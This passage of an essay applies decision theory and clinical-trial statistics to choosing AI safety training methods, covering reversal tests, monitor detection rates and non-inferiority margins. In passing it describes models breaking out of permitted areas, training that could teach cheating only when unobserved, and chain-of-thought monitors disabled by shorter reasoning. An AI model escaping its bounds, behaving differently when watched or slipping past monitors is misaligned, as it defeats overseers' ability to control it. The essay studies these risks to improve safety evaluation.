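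Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar defence of human traits, that evolution has already tuned them. They accept it only if the trait plays the same role now as in the Stone Age, the trade-offs are unchanged, evolution had time to find the best value, and it selected for what people care about. A taste for sugar fails this test because sugar is no longer scarce. These conditions are easy to adapt to a tuned safety method. Its defenders should be able to say that the next model will face the same kinds of request, that mistakes will do about as much harm as before, that the engineers tried enough settings, and that they tuned the method to reduce actual harm rather than, for example, the number of complaints.

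### Would the developer switch back?

Some people who oppose changing something in either direction can fairly answer that any change would be expensive or risky. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with this answer. In their example, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and most people would agree to use it. Years after they use it, the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident. If people should not poison the water again to stay as they are, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong presumption that the therapy would have been good even without the accident.

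Many changes of safety method have no opposite. Safe-completion training, for example, differs in kind from refusal training, and making one stricter or looser will not produce the other. The first test therefore does not apply, but a developer can adapt the double test. Its reviewers can imagine that the company had to adopt the new method last year, perhaps because it temporarily lost the rights to the data that the old one needs. In this scenario, the data are now available again, and the company knows exactly as much about each method as it really does today. If the reviewers would not switch back, they should ask why they are reluctant to adopt the new method now.

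The clause about equal knowledge is essential because people who imagine that the company has already used the new method for a year can easily treat that year's imagined success as real evidence for the method.

The adapted test can also mislead when switching is expensive. Bostrom and Ord say that the double test already allows for the costs of change, because anyone who answers it has to weigh them. In their example, returning to a poisoned state would take effort and bring no benefit. But suppose the old safety method is worth $400,000 more to a company than the new one, and switching in either direction costs $500,000. If the company already used the new method, it would be right not to switch back, even though the new method is worse. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by first asking which method they would pick if the company had neither, as in the neutral version of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's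 questionnaire, and then adding the cost of switching.

Neither test can settle which method is better. Someone who thinks refusals should be stricter than they are passes the reversal test but may still be wrong. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. The test is therefore suitable for a change from 30% refusals to 28%, but not for a change to zero. There are also sometimes good reasons to keep the status quo. They give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and leave doors and clothes the wrong size.

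### A record in use

The best reason to keep a method is often that people have watched it work. The strength of this reason depends on whether they would have noticed the method failing.

Suppose a monitor has reviewed 2 million conversations under the existing method and found 40 failures. If the monitor catches a tenth of all failures, there were about 400, or 1 in 5,000 conversations. If it catches a hundredth, there were about 4,000, or 1 in 500. The new method has had no failures in 10,000 carefully checked test conversations, which means, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. That is better than the existing method if the monitor catches a hundredth of failures, but if it catches a tenth, nobody can yet say which method is better. The easiest way to make progress may be to test the monitor rather than the new method, by planting known failures among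 the conversations and counting how many it flags. A very poor monitor is a realistic possibility, as Anthropic found after Mythos 5's PyPI attack.

Supporters of the new method can also run it on the recorded cases where the old one failed or nearly failed. They should include a random sample of cases that the old method handled well, because otherwise they will see the improvements but miss any new failures.

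How far such a record applies to a stronger model depends on what it covers. Some of it covers what users ask for, which tricks they try and how often. That should change slowly, although a more capable model will attract new uses. The rest covers the model's own conduct, and here a good record may partly reflect a lack of capability. Suppose a model working on its own broke out of its permitted area in 10 of 100,000 tasks, but was capable of breaking out in only 1,000 of them. It broke out in 1% of the tasks where it could. If its successor is capable of breaking out in 50,000 of 100,000 tasks and does so at the same rate, it will break out 500 times. The developer should therefore count failures as a share of the cases in which the model could have failed.

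A trend over several models is better evidence than a single figure. If an existing method left failure rates of 3%, 3% and 3% in three successive models, a developer has some grounds to expect 3% in the fourth. If the rates were 1%, 2% and 4%, it should expect a higher rate next time. Even a steady rate can change in the next model, and a mild problem can become severe while occurring just as often. The severity of Mythos 5's biased reasoning surprised Anthropic. Evidence for the new method should be discounted for the same reasons, and often more heavily, because it tends to come from even smaller models. A record from weaker models is therefore a reason to prefer the old method only to the extent that it covers more generations than the new method's record, or generations closer to the next one.

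### Costs, dependencies and fences

The cost of switching is the easiest reason to check, because people who want to keep the existing method can list what switching requires: new training data, engineers' time, repeated tests and perhaps a delayed release. Bostrom and Ord point out that people tend to exaggerate such costs, which arise once, while the benefits are permanent. In AI, though, the benefits may not last long. If a new method prevents harm worth $100,000 a month and costs $500,000 to introduce, it pays for itself after five months, so a developer that expects to replace it again after four should keep its current method. Much of the cost disappears if the developer waits for the next model, which it will have to train and test anyway.

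Money already spent on the old method is not a cost of switching, though people often treat it as one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the investigation into the collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which found that the government agency responsible had never stopped building a dam once it had started, even after discovering safety flaws. They also note that analysing a decision takes effort, so it can be rational to do it once and keep the result until circumstances change significantly. For a safety method, the arrival of a new model is usually such a change.

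A developer may also have adjusted its other safeguards to the existing method, so switching to a better method can make the whole system less safe. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 attacks get past the model's training, and an output filter stops 80% of those, so 10 succeed. With the new training, only 30 get past the model, but the filter stops only half of them because the harmful answers look unfamiliar, so 15 succeed. If the developer retrains the filter to catch 80% again, only 6 succeed. A test of the training alone would not reveal the problem or the remedy, so anyone who raises this objection is asking for a test of the complete system, before and after the other parts are adjusted.

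Some dependencies are harder to spot. One of Anthropic's monitors relied on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. A training method that shortened the chain of thought could disable such a monitor while improving every score for behaviour.

The English writer G. K. Chesterton described the general form of this worry in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can say what the fence is for, and then may allow him to remove it. Chesterton argued that somebody had built the fence for a reason, so a person who sees no reason for it has probably not understood the situation.

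Anthropic's decision to leave its early alignment environments out of Mythos 5 is a partial example. The company knew what the environments were for, but its tests apparently didn't detect their benefit. This can easily happen with a training method, because training changes a model in ways that nobody intended or wrote down.

Developers cannot apply Chesterton's rule literally, because nobody can say everything that a training method does to a model. A developer that insisted on a full explanation would never remove anything. A limited search for the method's effects is a reasonable substitute. The developer reads the original case for the method and consults the people who introduced it. It then trains a small model without the method and tests it widely, including on behaviour the method was never meant to affect. If a serious search finds nothing, the objection to removing the method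 is much weaker.

The possibility that a method has unknown benefits should not count for too much, even before anyone has looked for them, because the method can also have unknown harmful effects. Bostrom and Ord likewise argue that, for risk in general, uncertainty favours the status quo only if the unexpected losses from a change are likely to outweigh the unexpected gains. There is some reason to expect this with an old safety method, because engineers have spent years designing other things to work with it. That reason is weaker for a method introduced only two models ago.

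### Preferring the new

People can also favour a method because it is new. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of this. Experiments have found a preference for action in some settings. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked people to judge managers who either changed a production process or left it as it was. When people did not know the outcome, they thought better of the managers who made the change. In their vaccination paper, Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people favoured action when the decision maker held a position of responsibility. A head of safety is in such a position after a public failure, and replacing the failed method is the most visible thing she can do.

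Reviewers can check for status quo bias by imagining the swap in reverse. Suppose the new method had been in use for two years, and someone now proposed replacing it with the old one, based on the test results the old one actually has. If the reviewers would demand five training runs and an outside check before agreeing, they should demand the same of the new method. A lack of enthusiasm for the proposal would prove nothing, because the old method may be worse.

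The risk of overrating a new method is greater when its inventors evaluate it, even if they are honest. Suppose the new and old methods are each tried on 200 cases, and each produces 10 clear failures and 20 answers that a grader could mark either way. If the inventor passes 15 of those unclear answers for the new method and 10 for the old one, the new method will have 15 failures and the old one 20. The new method then appears to fail a quarter less often, entirely because of the grading. Choosing the best of many versions of the new method can inflate its results further.

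Hiding which method produced which answer removes this advantage and counters attachment to the old method. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a series of live television advertisements in which 100 loyal Budweiser drinkers tasted two beers from unmarked containers, and about half preferred the rival brand, Schlitz. Safety reviewers could likewise judge the results of methods A and B before learning which one the company uses. They would then need to be told, because a record in use, the cost of switching and the fit with other safeguards all depend on which method is already there. But they would already have committed to a judgment of the test results, so anyone who wanted to overrule those results would have to name the reason and say how much weight it should carry.

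## How much evidence is enough when the current method is unreliable

While a developer waits for proof that a new safety method is better, it has to rely on the existing one. Waiting does little harm if the existing method rarely fails, but if it fails often, waiting can do more harm than adopting a new method that may turn out to be worse. The developer can compare the expected loss from each option.

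### Choosing without statistical significance

Claxton's rule for health services is to adopt whichever treatment has the better expected result, whether or not the difference between the two is statistically significant. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one so large, by convention less than one time in 20. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001) gives the reasons for ignoring significance. A patient has to get one treatment or the other, so nobody can defer the choice. Getting the worse treatment does the same harm whether it is the old one or the new one, and it is a "historical accident" which of them is current practice.

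They applied the rule to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, compared with no treatment. Valuing a year of healthy life at $50,000, they estimated that the drug's benefits exceeded its costs by $1,220 per patient over about four years. The drug had only a 68% chance of being worth its cost, so a reviewer who insisted on 95% would have rejected it. They calculated that present and future American patients would lose an expected 21,279 years of healthy life if it were rejected.

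Uncertainty matters to the separate decision about whether to do more research, which is worthwhile only if it might prevent a wrong choice. Research is worth at most the value of perfect information, which is the expected loss that a decision maker would avoid by learning the truth before choosing. For donepezil, that value was $339 million. The drug's trial had lasted only 24 weeks, so 13 experts estimated how long the benefit would last. Learning the duration alone would have been worth up to $270 million. On this reasoning, a health service should prescribe the drug now and also run a longer study if the study costs less than its information is worth.

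A smaller trial can be enough to decide whether to adopt a new treatment. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* used data from a real trial to examine what would have happened with fewer patients. Statistical significance became harder to reach, but the conclusion about adopting the treatment hardly changed. This was an easy case because the treatment both improved health and saved money.

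Claxton's rule may seem to reward lucky results in small trials. It doesn't if the decision maker takes earlier beliefs into account, as Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, shows with an innovation that costs $10,000 to adopt. Before the trial, the decision maker expects a benefit of around zero, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The rule is then to adopt the innovation if

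estimated benefit > C × (1 + (s/σ₀)²),

where C is the cost of adoption, s is the standard error of the trial's estimate and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the earlier beliefs. If the standard error is $10,000, the estimate has to exceed $10,100. If it is $100,000, the estimate has to exceed $20,000, because more of it may be luck. A rule that required an estimate significantly above zero would demand about $19,600 and $196,000. With a very precise trial, such a rule can also be too lenient. If the standard error were $1,000, it would approve an innovation with an estimated benefit of $2,000, a fifth of what it costs.

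### How a bad existing method changes the decision

In an invented example, the existing safety method fails in 4% of relevant cases. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the new method fails in 2% and a 20% chance that it fails in 7%. The new method's expected failure rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 7% = 3.0%,

so the developer should adopt it, despite a one-in-five chance that it is worse.

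A perfect trial would tell the developer which of the two rates is the true one. It would then use the new method if the rate is 2% and keep the existing one if the rate is 7%. The expected failure rate with such a trial is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%.

The trial is therefore worth at most a 0.6 percentage point reduction in the failure rate. If the model will handle a million relevant cases, that is 6,000 fewer failures, which could justify quite an expensive trial.

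Now suppose the existing method fails in 10% of cases. The new method is better whether it fails in 2% or 7%, so a trial to find out which rate is right cannot change which method we should choose.

The developer can also work out how sure it needs to be. Let p be the probability that the new method is better. Switching has the lower expected loss if p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, so p has to exceed

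loss ÷ (gain + loss).

A developer might believe that a new method fails in either 2% or 7% of cases. If the existing method fails in 4%, switching would either lower the failure rate by 2 percentage points or raise it by 3, so the developer needs to be more than 60% sure that the new method is better. If the existing method fails in 6%, switching would either lower the rate by 4 points or raise it by 1, so the developer needs to be only 20% sure. If the existing method fails in more than 7%, the developer needs no further evidence that the new method is better, as long as its beliefs about the new method are right.

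By the same formula, a developer that demands 95% certainty is treating a mistaken switch as 19 times as bad as a mistaken refusal to switch. *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* (Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2025) describes hypothesis testing as a special case of decision theory. Sometimes a mistaken switch really is that much worse, and a strict test is then suitable, but a developer should be able to explain why this is true in its own case.

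A strict standard can also discourage people from proposing bad methods. If a trial takes a team one month of work and the team values adoption at 20 months of work, it gains on average from submitting a method it knows is useless whenever such methods pass more than 1 time in 20. This is a good reason for strictness if teams do the work of trials themselves and hide what they know, but a weaker one if they have to disclose their earlier results.

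### The cost of a mistake

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis always depends on how serious a mistake would be. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. They should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

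Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to others. An error about a hypothesis does no harm until somebody acts on it, and the same probability that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too low to justify vaccinating children.

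Rudner had anticipated this reply. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has already decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

Jeffrey's division of labour is mostly right for safety methods. A company may consider the same new filter for a homework helper and for a model that advises virologists. Its testers can report one probability that the filter is better, and the people responsible for each product can decide whether that probability is high enough. But Rudner's point still applies to the testers, who decide which borderline answers count as failures and when to stop looking for more. If they make those decisions with the homework helper in mind, their figure may be too optimistic for the virologists' model, so they should also report how they made those decisions.

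### A small chance of disaster

The new method in the example could fail in 2% or 7% of cases, but it might also go wrong in a way that nobody expected. A training method meant to stop a model from cheating might teach it to cheat only when nobody is looking. Suppose the developer gives a 2% chance to a disaster in which the new method fails in 90% of cases, and lowers the chance of the 2% failure rate from 0.80 to 0.78. The expected failure rate is now

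0.78 × 2% + 0.20 × 7% + 0.02 × 90% = 4.76%.

The new method no longer beats an existing method that fails in 4% of cases. It still beats one that fails in 10%, but perfect information would now be useful. In the disaster case, the developer would know to keep the existing method and would avoid 80 percentage points of extra failures. That case has a 2% probability, so perfect information would lower the expected failure rate by 1.6 percentage points.

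The table gives the value of perfect information, in percentage points, for several existing methods.

| Existing method's failure rate | No disaster possible | 2% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.10 |
| 6% | 0.2 | 1.88 |
| 7% | 0 | 1.66 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.60 |

As the existing method gets worse, it matters less whether the new one fails in 2% or 7% of cases. Ruling out a disaster, such as a new method that fails in 90% of cases, remains almost as valuable, because that would be far worse than any of the existing methods in the table. When the existing method is bad, a new one therefore needs less evidence that it is better, but almost as much testing for disastrous failures.

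Comparing failure rates and searching for disasters require different tests. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 7%, the developer needs a couple of hundred similar cases. If the new method failed in 90% of the cases a tester might try, five cases would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance of five successes in a row would be 1 in 100,000. The disasters that testers miss occur only in situations they didn't think of, or only when the model detects no sign of a test. So a search for disasters should cover many kinds of situation, even if testers try each only a few times.

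An imperfect search can still change the decision. Suppose it catches half of all disasters and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a disaster falls from 2% to about 1%, and the new method's expected failure rate falls from 4.76% to 3.9%. That is just low enough to beat an existing method that fails in 4% of cases.

A search also takes time, during which the existing method keeps failing. Suppose the existing method fails in 10% of cases and the model will be in use for a year. Adopting the new method immediately, without a search, gives an expected failure rate of 4.76% for the whole year. Waiting for a perfect search to finish first gives an expected rate of 10% during the search and 3.16% afterwards, so waiting is better if the search takes less than about 2.8 months. If the existing method failed in 30% of cases, that limit would fall to about half a month.

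### "The old method fails, so try the new one"

People who want to replace a failing method often argue like this:

1. The existing method often fails.
2. The new method will probably fail less often.
3. The developer has to use one or the other.
4. So it should use the new method.

The first premise is often true, but "fails" has to mean that the current method has a high failure rate in the cases where the developer would use the new one. The developer can't simply substitute a single failure, or a high failure rate in tests designed to provoke failures, for the 10% in the example.

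The second premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the existing method may be failing for a reason that would also affect the new one. Suppose the developer measured the existing method's 4% failure rate on its current model and based its estimates for the new method on that model too. On the next model, the existing method fails in 10% of cases. If the developer still expects the new method to fail in 2% or 7% of cases, it is assuming that whatever made the existing method worse won't affect the new one.

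The next model may be harder to control with either method. If both failure rates are 2.5 times as high, the new method will fail in 5% or 17.5% of cases. Its expected failure rate is 7.5%, which is still better than the existing method's 10%, but there is again a one-in-five chance that it is worse. A trial to establish which rate is right could now reduce the expected failure rate by up to 1.5 percentage points, rather than not at all. A developer should therefore find out why the existing method got worse before concluding that almost anything would be better.

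The conclusion may be false even if all three premises are true. In one example, the existing method fails in 4% of cases, and the new one has a 78% chance of being better but might be a disaster. The new method's expected failure rate is higher because the unlikely disaster outweighs the probable improvement. To fix the argument, its supporters have to replace "will probably fail less often" with "has the lower expected loss". They then have to say how they count irreversible harm, how much they dislike risk and where their probabilities come from.

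### Harm that nobody can undo

A better expected result is not always enough to justify approving a treatment. In *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) advise Britain's National Health Service to consider waiting if approval would commit money it cannot get back, such as the cost of equipment or training, and research might soon change the decision. Approval can also prevent the research, because doctors may think it unethical to deny an approved treatment to half the patients in a trial, and the manufacturer has less reason to fund it. A health service may then do better to offer the treatment only to patients in a study, even when it expects the treatment to be worthwhile.

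The first version of the example involves no disaster. The model will encounter a million relevant cases, 100,000 of them during a perfect trial, and the existing method fails in 4% of cases.

- If the developer adopts the new method permanently without a trial, it can expect 30,000 failures.
- If it keeps the existing method until the trial ends and then uses the better one, it can expect 25,600.
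- If it adopts the new method at once, runs the trial anyway and can switch back, it can expect 24,600.

The new method has the better expected result whether or not the developer can switch back. The developer should adopt it now if switching back is possible, but should wait if adoption would be permanent.

A developer can usually restore an old filter quickly, but to restore an old training method, it has to train the model again. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it can't recall the copies that other people have made. It should also consider whether anyone will still be able to compare the two methods after the switch, because once every new model has been trained with the new method, nobody may want to pay to train another with the old one.

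Harm from a new method may be permanent even if the developer can reverse its decision to adopt the method. Harm from the existing method may also be permanent, just as some patients may die while a health service waits for better evidence. Permanent harm is therefore a reason to prefer the existing method only if the new one would cause more of it.

### Aversion to risk

In the calculations so far, a 90% failure rate counts as nine times as bad as a 10% rate, but it could be much worse than that. A company can apologise for occasional failures and repair the damage, but constant failures might overwhelm everyone who has to deal with them, and criminals would soon hear about a model that nearly always helps them.

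One way to represent this is to square the failure rates, so that a rate nine times as high counts as 81 times as bad. An existing method that fails in 10% of cases then scores 100. The new method, with its 2% chance of disaster, scores

0.78 × 4 + 0.20 × 49 + 0.02 × 8,100 ≈ 175,

so the developer should keep the existing method, even though it expects more failures. Without the chance of disaster, the new method scores 13. That is better even than an existing method that fails in 4% of cases, which scores 16.

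This doesn't refute Claxton's rule. Claxton and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may legitimately worry about rare catastrophes or dislike risk, and reply that they should include this in their measure of the outcome. The developer still chooses the lowest expected loss, but measures loss differently. The reply is sound, but choosing the measure is difficult. Squaring is only one option, and a developer could pick a measure that gives the answer it wants, so it should choose one before it sees the results and use it for every method.

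If nobody has tried the existing method on the next model, that method may also have a small chance of disaster. The developer should include that chance when comparing the two methods, so aversion to risk does not automatically favour the existing one.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody can measure a 2% chance that a new training method will go disastrously wrong, but an explicit guess at least lets other people dispute it. Critics of decision theory in medicine have objected that a treatment's consequences are often too uncertain for meaningful figures. Claxton and colleagues reply that people who avoid explicit guesses make hidden ones. For example, an American regulator considered only the 24 weeks for which it had trial results on donepezil. It was in effect assuming that the drug stopped working after that, which many doctors would not have believed.

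The developer also doesn't need an exact figure for the chance of disaster. If the existing method fails in 10% of cases, the new one has the lower expected failure rate as long as its chance of disaster is below about 8%. If the existing method fails in 4%, that chance has to be below about 1.1%. A developer that has made 50 broadly similar changes to its training without a disaster can be 95% confident that the rate of disasters among such changes is below about 6%. That is low enough to justify replacing the method that fails in 10% of cases, but replacing the one that fails in 4% would require more than 260 such changes without a disaster. This estimate depends on the past changes being similar to the new method, and a really new kind of method may have no comparable record.

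In a thesis on scientific uncertainty, Bradley recommends representing such beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. If experts' estimates of the chance of disaster range from 0.5% to 5%, replacing the method that fails in 10% of cases is the better choice under every estimate. For the method that fails in 4%, the better choice depends on which estimate is used, so more evidence about the chance of disaster would be especially useful.

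The economist Charles Manski has studied how to choose a treatment without assigning probabilities to the possible truths. In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019), he argues that statistical decision theory should replace hypothesis tests in making this choice. One way to judge a rule for choosing treatments is by its regret, which is how much worse its choices turn out, on average, than those of someone who knew which treatment was better.

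Suppose that in the earlier test, with 200 attempts on each filter, the existing filter really lets through 6% of attacks and the new one 4%. A developer that chooses whichever filter did better in the test will wrongly keep the existing one about 18% of the time, with an average regret of about 0.4 percentage points. A developer that switches only after a statistically significant improvement will wrongly keep it about 85% of the time, with an average regret of about 1.7 points. If the true rates are reversed, the first developer will wrongly switch about 18% of the time and the second almost never.

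Researchers usually make a trial large enough to have a good chance of a significant result if the treatment works. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, propose making it large enough that choices based on its results are close to the best possible. A developer that can do only a few training runs might find this second standard easier to meet.

A rule that minimises the largest possible regret is more cautious when a disaster is possible. If the existing method fails in 10% of cases, keeping it can turn out at most 8 points worse than switching, while switching can turn out 80 points worse than keeping it. The rule therefore favours keeping the existing method, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Jeffrey called a similar rule, which minimises the worst possible risk, the counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism", and the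 criticism applies here too. Any new method might conceivably be a disaster, so a developer that followed such a rule strictly could never replace an existing method.

Manski (2024), in *Personalized patient care under uncertainty*, says that a decision maker should first rule out any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. He says there is no optimal way to choose among the remaining options, only "various reasonable ways". In the version without a disaster, the first step alone rules out an existing method that fails in 10% of cases. When a disaster is possible, the developer has to judge at least roughly how likely it is.

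### Not releasing the model

Claxton's argument assumes that the patient must get one treatment or the other. A developer often has a third option, which is not to release the model. When that option is available, the third premise of the argument for replacing a failing method is false.

If a developer withholds a model, people lose whatever good it would have done. Suppose the developer judges this loss to be as bad as a 4% failure rate. If the existing method fails in 10% of cases, releasing the model with that method is the worst option, so the developer has to choose between using the new method and withholding the model. This comparison is the same as one between the new method and an existing method that fails in 4% of cases. If a disaster is possible, the new method's expected failure rate of 4.76% is too high, and the developer should withhold the model. If an imperfect search then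 lowers that rate to 3.9%, the developer should release the model with the new method.

The existing method's failures strengthen the case for a new one only if the developer would otherwise use the existing method. If the developer would otherwise withhold the model, it doesn't matter whether the existing method fails in 10% of cases or 50%. A team that says "anything is better than what we have now" may be right that the new method is better and still be wrong to recommend a release.

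The harm from withholding a model depends on what people will use instead. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its users still had GPT-6 Astra, so they probably lost much less than they would have without an earlier model. The company may have lost a good deal of revenue, but it should not count this as harm to users. Otherwise, developers will require less evidence of safety for models they expect to be more profitable.

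Sometimes the third option is unavailable or disruptive. If millions of people already rely on a model, withdrawing it may disrupt their work, and the developer may have to choose quickly between two imperfect filters. A developer may also keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Withholding the model avoids the risk to the public from a release, but the developer still has to choose a safety method for internal use, and the model may still do harm outside the company, as the break-ins during security tests showed.

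## What a new method must be compared with

To calculate an expected loss, a developer needs failure rates for the new method and for whatever it would otherwise use. These rates come from trials, and a badly chosen comparison group can make a poor method look good.

### Better, or not much worse

A superiority trial tests whether the new method is better than the existing one, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is no more than a stated margin worse. Developers have reason to run a non-inferiority trial when the new method has another advantage, such as lower cost or fewer refusals of honest requests, and roughly equal safety would be enough.

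Both tests use the 95% confidence interval for the new method's failure rate minus the existing method's. A positive difference means the new method is worse.

- The new method is superior if the whole interval lies below zero.
- It is non-inferior if the upper end of the interval lies below the margin, which the developer has to fix before seeing the results.

In the earlier test of two filters, the new filter was superior with 1,000 attempts on each. With 200 attempts on each, the interval included the new filter being up to 2.3 points worse than the old one, so it would fail the superiority test and pass the non-inferiority test only if the margin were above 2.3 points.

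Now suppose an existing method fails in 4.0% of cases and a cheaper new one in 4.2%, and the developer has set a margin of 1 percentage point. With 3,000 cases per group, the upper end of the interval is

0.002 + 1.96 × √((0.040 × 0.960 + 0.042 × 0.958) / 3,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points, and the new method fails the test. With 6,000 cases per group and the same failure rates, the upper end is about 0.9 points and it passes. If both methods really failed in 4% of cases, the developer would need about 6,000 cases per group for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would raise that to about 24,000.

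This calculation treats the cases as independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 scenarios contain much less information than 3,000 separate scenarios, and variation between training runs adds uncertainty that more test cases cannot remove.

A new method can pass a non-inferiority test and still be definitely worse than the existing one. If the new method failed in 4.5% of 30,000 cases and the existing one in 4.0% of another 30,000, the interval would run from 0.2 to 0.8 points worse. The new method would pass with a 1-point margin even though the trial had shown it to be inferior. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), includes this outcome among its examples and says that the estimate and the width of the interval matter as well as whether the method passes.

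People sometimes mistake the absence of a significant difference for non-inferiority, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI agents invented safety training methods. An automatic check rejected a method for damaging the model's general abilities only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's. One test, of instruction following, had just 200 prompts, so a method could lose roughly 11 points on it and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged.

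In a non-inferiority test, the developer must show that the new method does not lower performance by more than an acceptable amount. If the model follows the instructions in 60% of prompts and the developer will accept a loss of 5 percentage points, the test needs about 1,500 prompts per group to give a method that does no damage an 80% chance of passing. With 200 prompts per group, the method would have to score nearly 5 points higher than the model without the new training to pass.

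### How a weak existing method spoils the test

The FDA's guidance sets two limits on the margin, which is how much worse a new drug may be than the existing one. The first limit is the existing drug's advantage over a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by more than that amount might be useless. The second limit is how much of that advantage doctors could accept losing, which is normally less than all of it.

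The FDA used both limits for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier placebo-controlled trials had together shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% limit of 2.1. The FDA took the cautious figure of 2.1 as streptokinase's whole benefit and decided that a new drug should preserve at least half of it. The death rate with reteplase therefore had to be less than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. Reteplase met this requirement, and the FDA approved it.

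In the example with the 1-point margin, suppose that a model with no safety method fails in 4.5% of cases. The existing method lowers the failure rate to 4.0%, a benefit of only half a point, so the margin is twice as large as the benefit. If a new method failed in 4.7% of 50,000 cases, the upper end of the interval for the difference would be about 0.95 points. The new method would pass the test even though it failed more often than the model with no safety method.

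A developer that followed the FDA's procedure would have to use a much smaller margin. Half of the existing method's benefit is 0.25 points, and a trial with that margin needs about 96,000 cases per group. Even that margin may be too large. If the developer had measured the 4.5% and the 4.0% on only 3,000 cases each, the interval for the existing method's benefit would run from −0.5 to 1.5 points. The lower end, which is the cautious estimate of the benefit, would be below zero, so no margin would be small enough.

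A superiority trial doesn't have this problem. If the new method's true failure rate is 2% and the existing method's is 4%, a trial with about 1,100 cases per group has an 80% chance of showing that the new one is better. So when the existing method barely works, its developer should usually require a new one to be better. The same reasoning applies to drugs for some conditions, such as depression. These drugs work, but trials often fail to distinguish them from a placebo, so a trial in which two of them do equally well may only mean that neither worked that time. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which an international group of regulators and drug companies developed, says that if trials fail in this way more than occasionally, "only superiority of the test drug would be interpretable".

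EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to the second limit when the FDA published a draft of its guidance. EFSPI argued that a new drug should only have to beat a placebo, and that any decision about how much of the old drug's benefit to preserve would be subjective. The argument has some force for drug approval, because approving a new drug leaves the old one on the market. But a developer that replaces a safety method takes the old one away from everybody, so it has to decide how much protection it is willing to give up.

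### A group with neither method

If the existing method is weak, a developer can add a third group to the trial, trained with neither method. The developer can then see whether the existing method still works, whether the new one works, and how the two compare. A draft guideline from the EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, similarly lists efficacy over an assumed placebo and non-inferiority to an existing treatment as separate aims.

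Medical researchers often can't include a placebo group, because they can't give a placebo to people with a deadly disease when an effective drug exists. They have to assume that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones. The FDA calls this the constancy assumption and gives an example in which it is doubtful. Certain heart failure drugs repeatedly reduced deaths in older trials, but patients now also take other medicines, and nobody knows whether the drugs still reduce deaths when added to those. The assumption is at least as doubtful for an AI safety method when the evidence comes from a previous model.

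Doctors may be unable to compare a new treatment with no treatment because that would deny patients care. AI developers seldom have this problem, since they can test an untreated model, one trained without the safety method, in a sealed environment, although a very capable model may need strong containment. The remaining obstacle is the cost of producing the untreated model. If safety training comes last, the developer already has that model as a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. If the developer mixes the safety method into months of other training, it has to train another branch without the method.

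The third group should ideally receive something in place of the safety method. Any additional training can change a model's behaviour, so a developer that trains one model on 10,000 safety examples could train another on 10,000 examples with no safety content, which is the closest equivalent to a placebo. Comparing the safety-trained model with the unmodified checkpoint shows the effect of the whole procedure, and comparing it with the placebo model shows how much of that effect comes from the safety content.

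Untreated models sometimes do surprisingly well. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tested a method that trains a model on safe answers it has written itself. They compared it with several existing methods and included the untreated models. One existing method, SafeChain, made some models much worse on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests:

| Size of Qwen3 model (parameters) | Harmful answers, untreated | Harmful answers after SafeChain |
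|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 36.1% | 57.5% |
| 4 billion | 8.3% | 41.2% |

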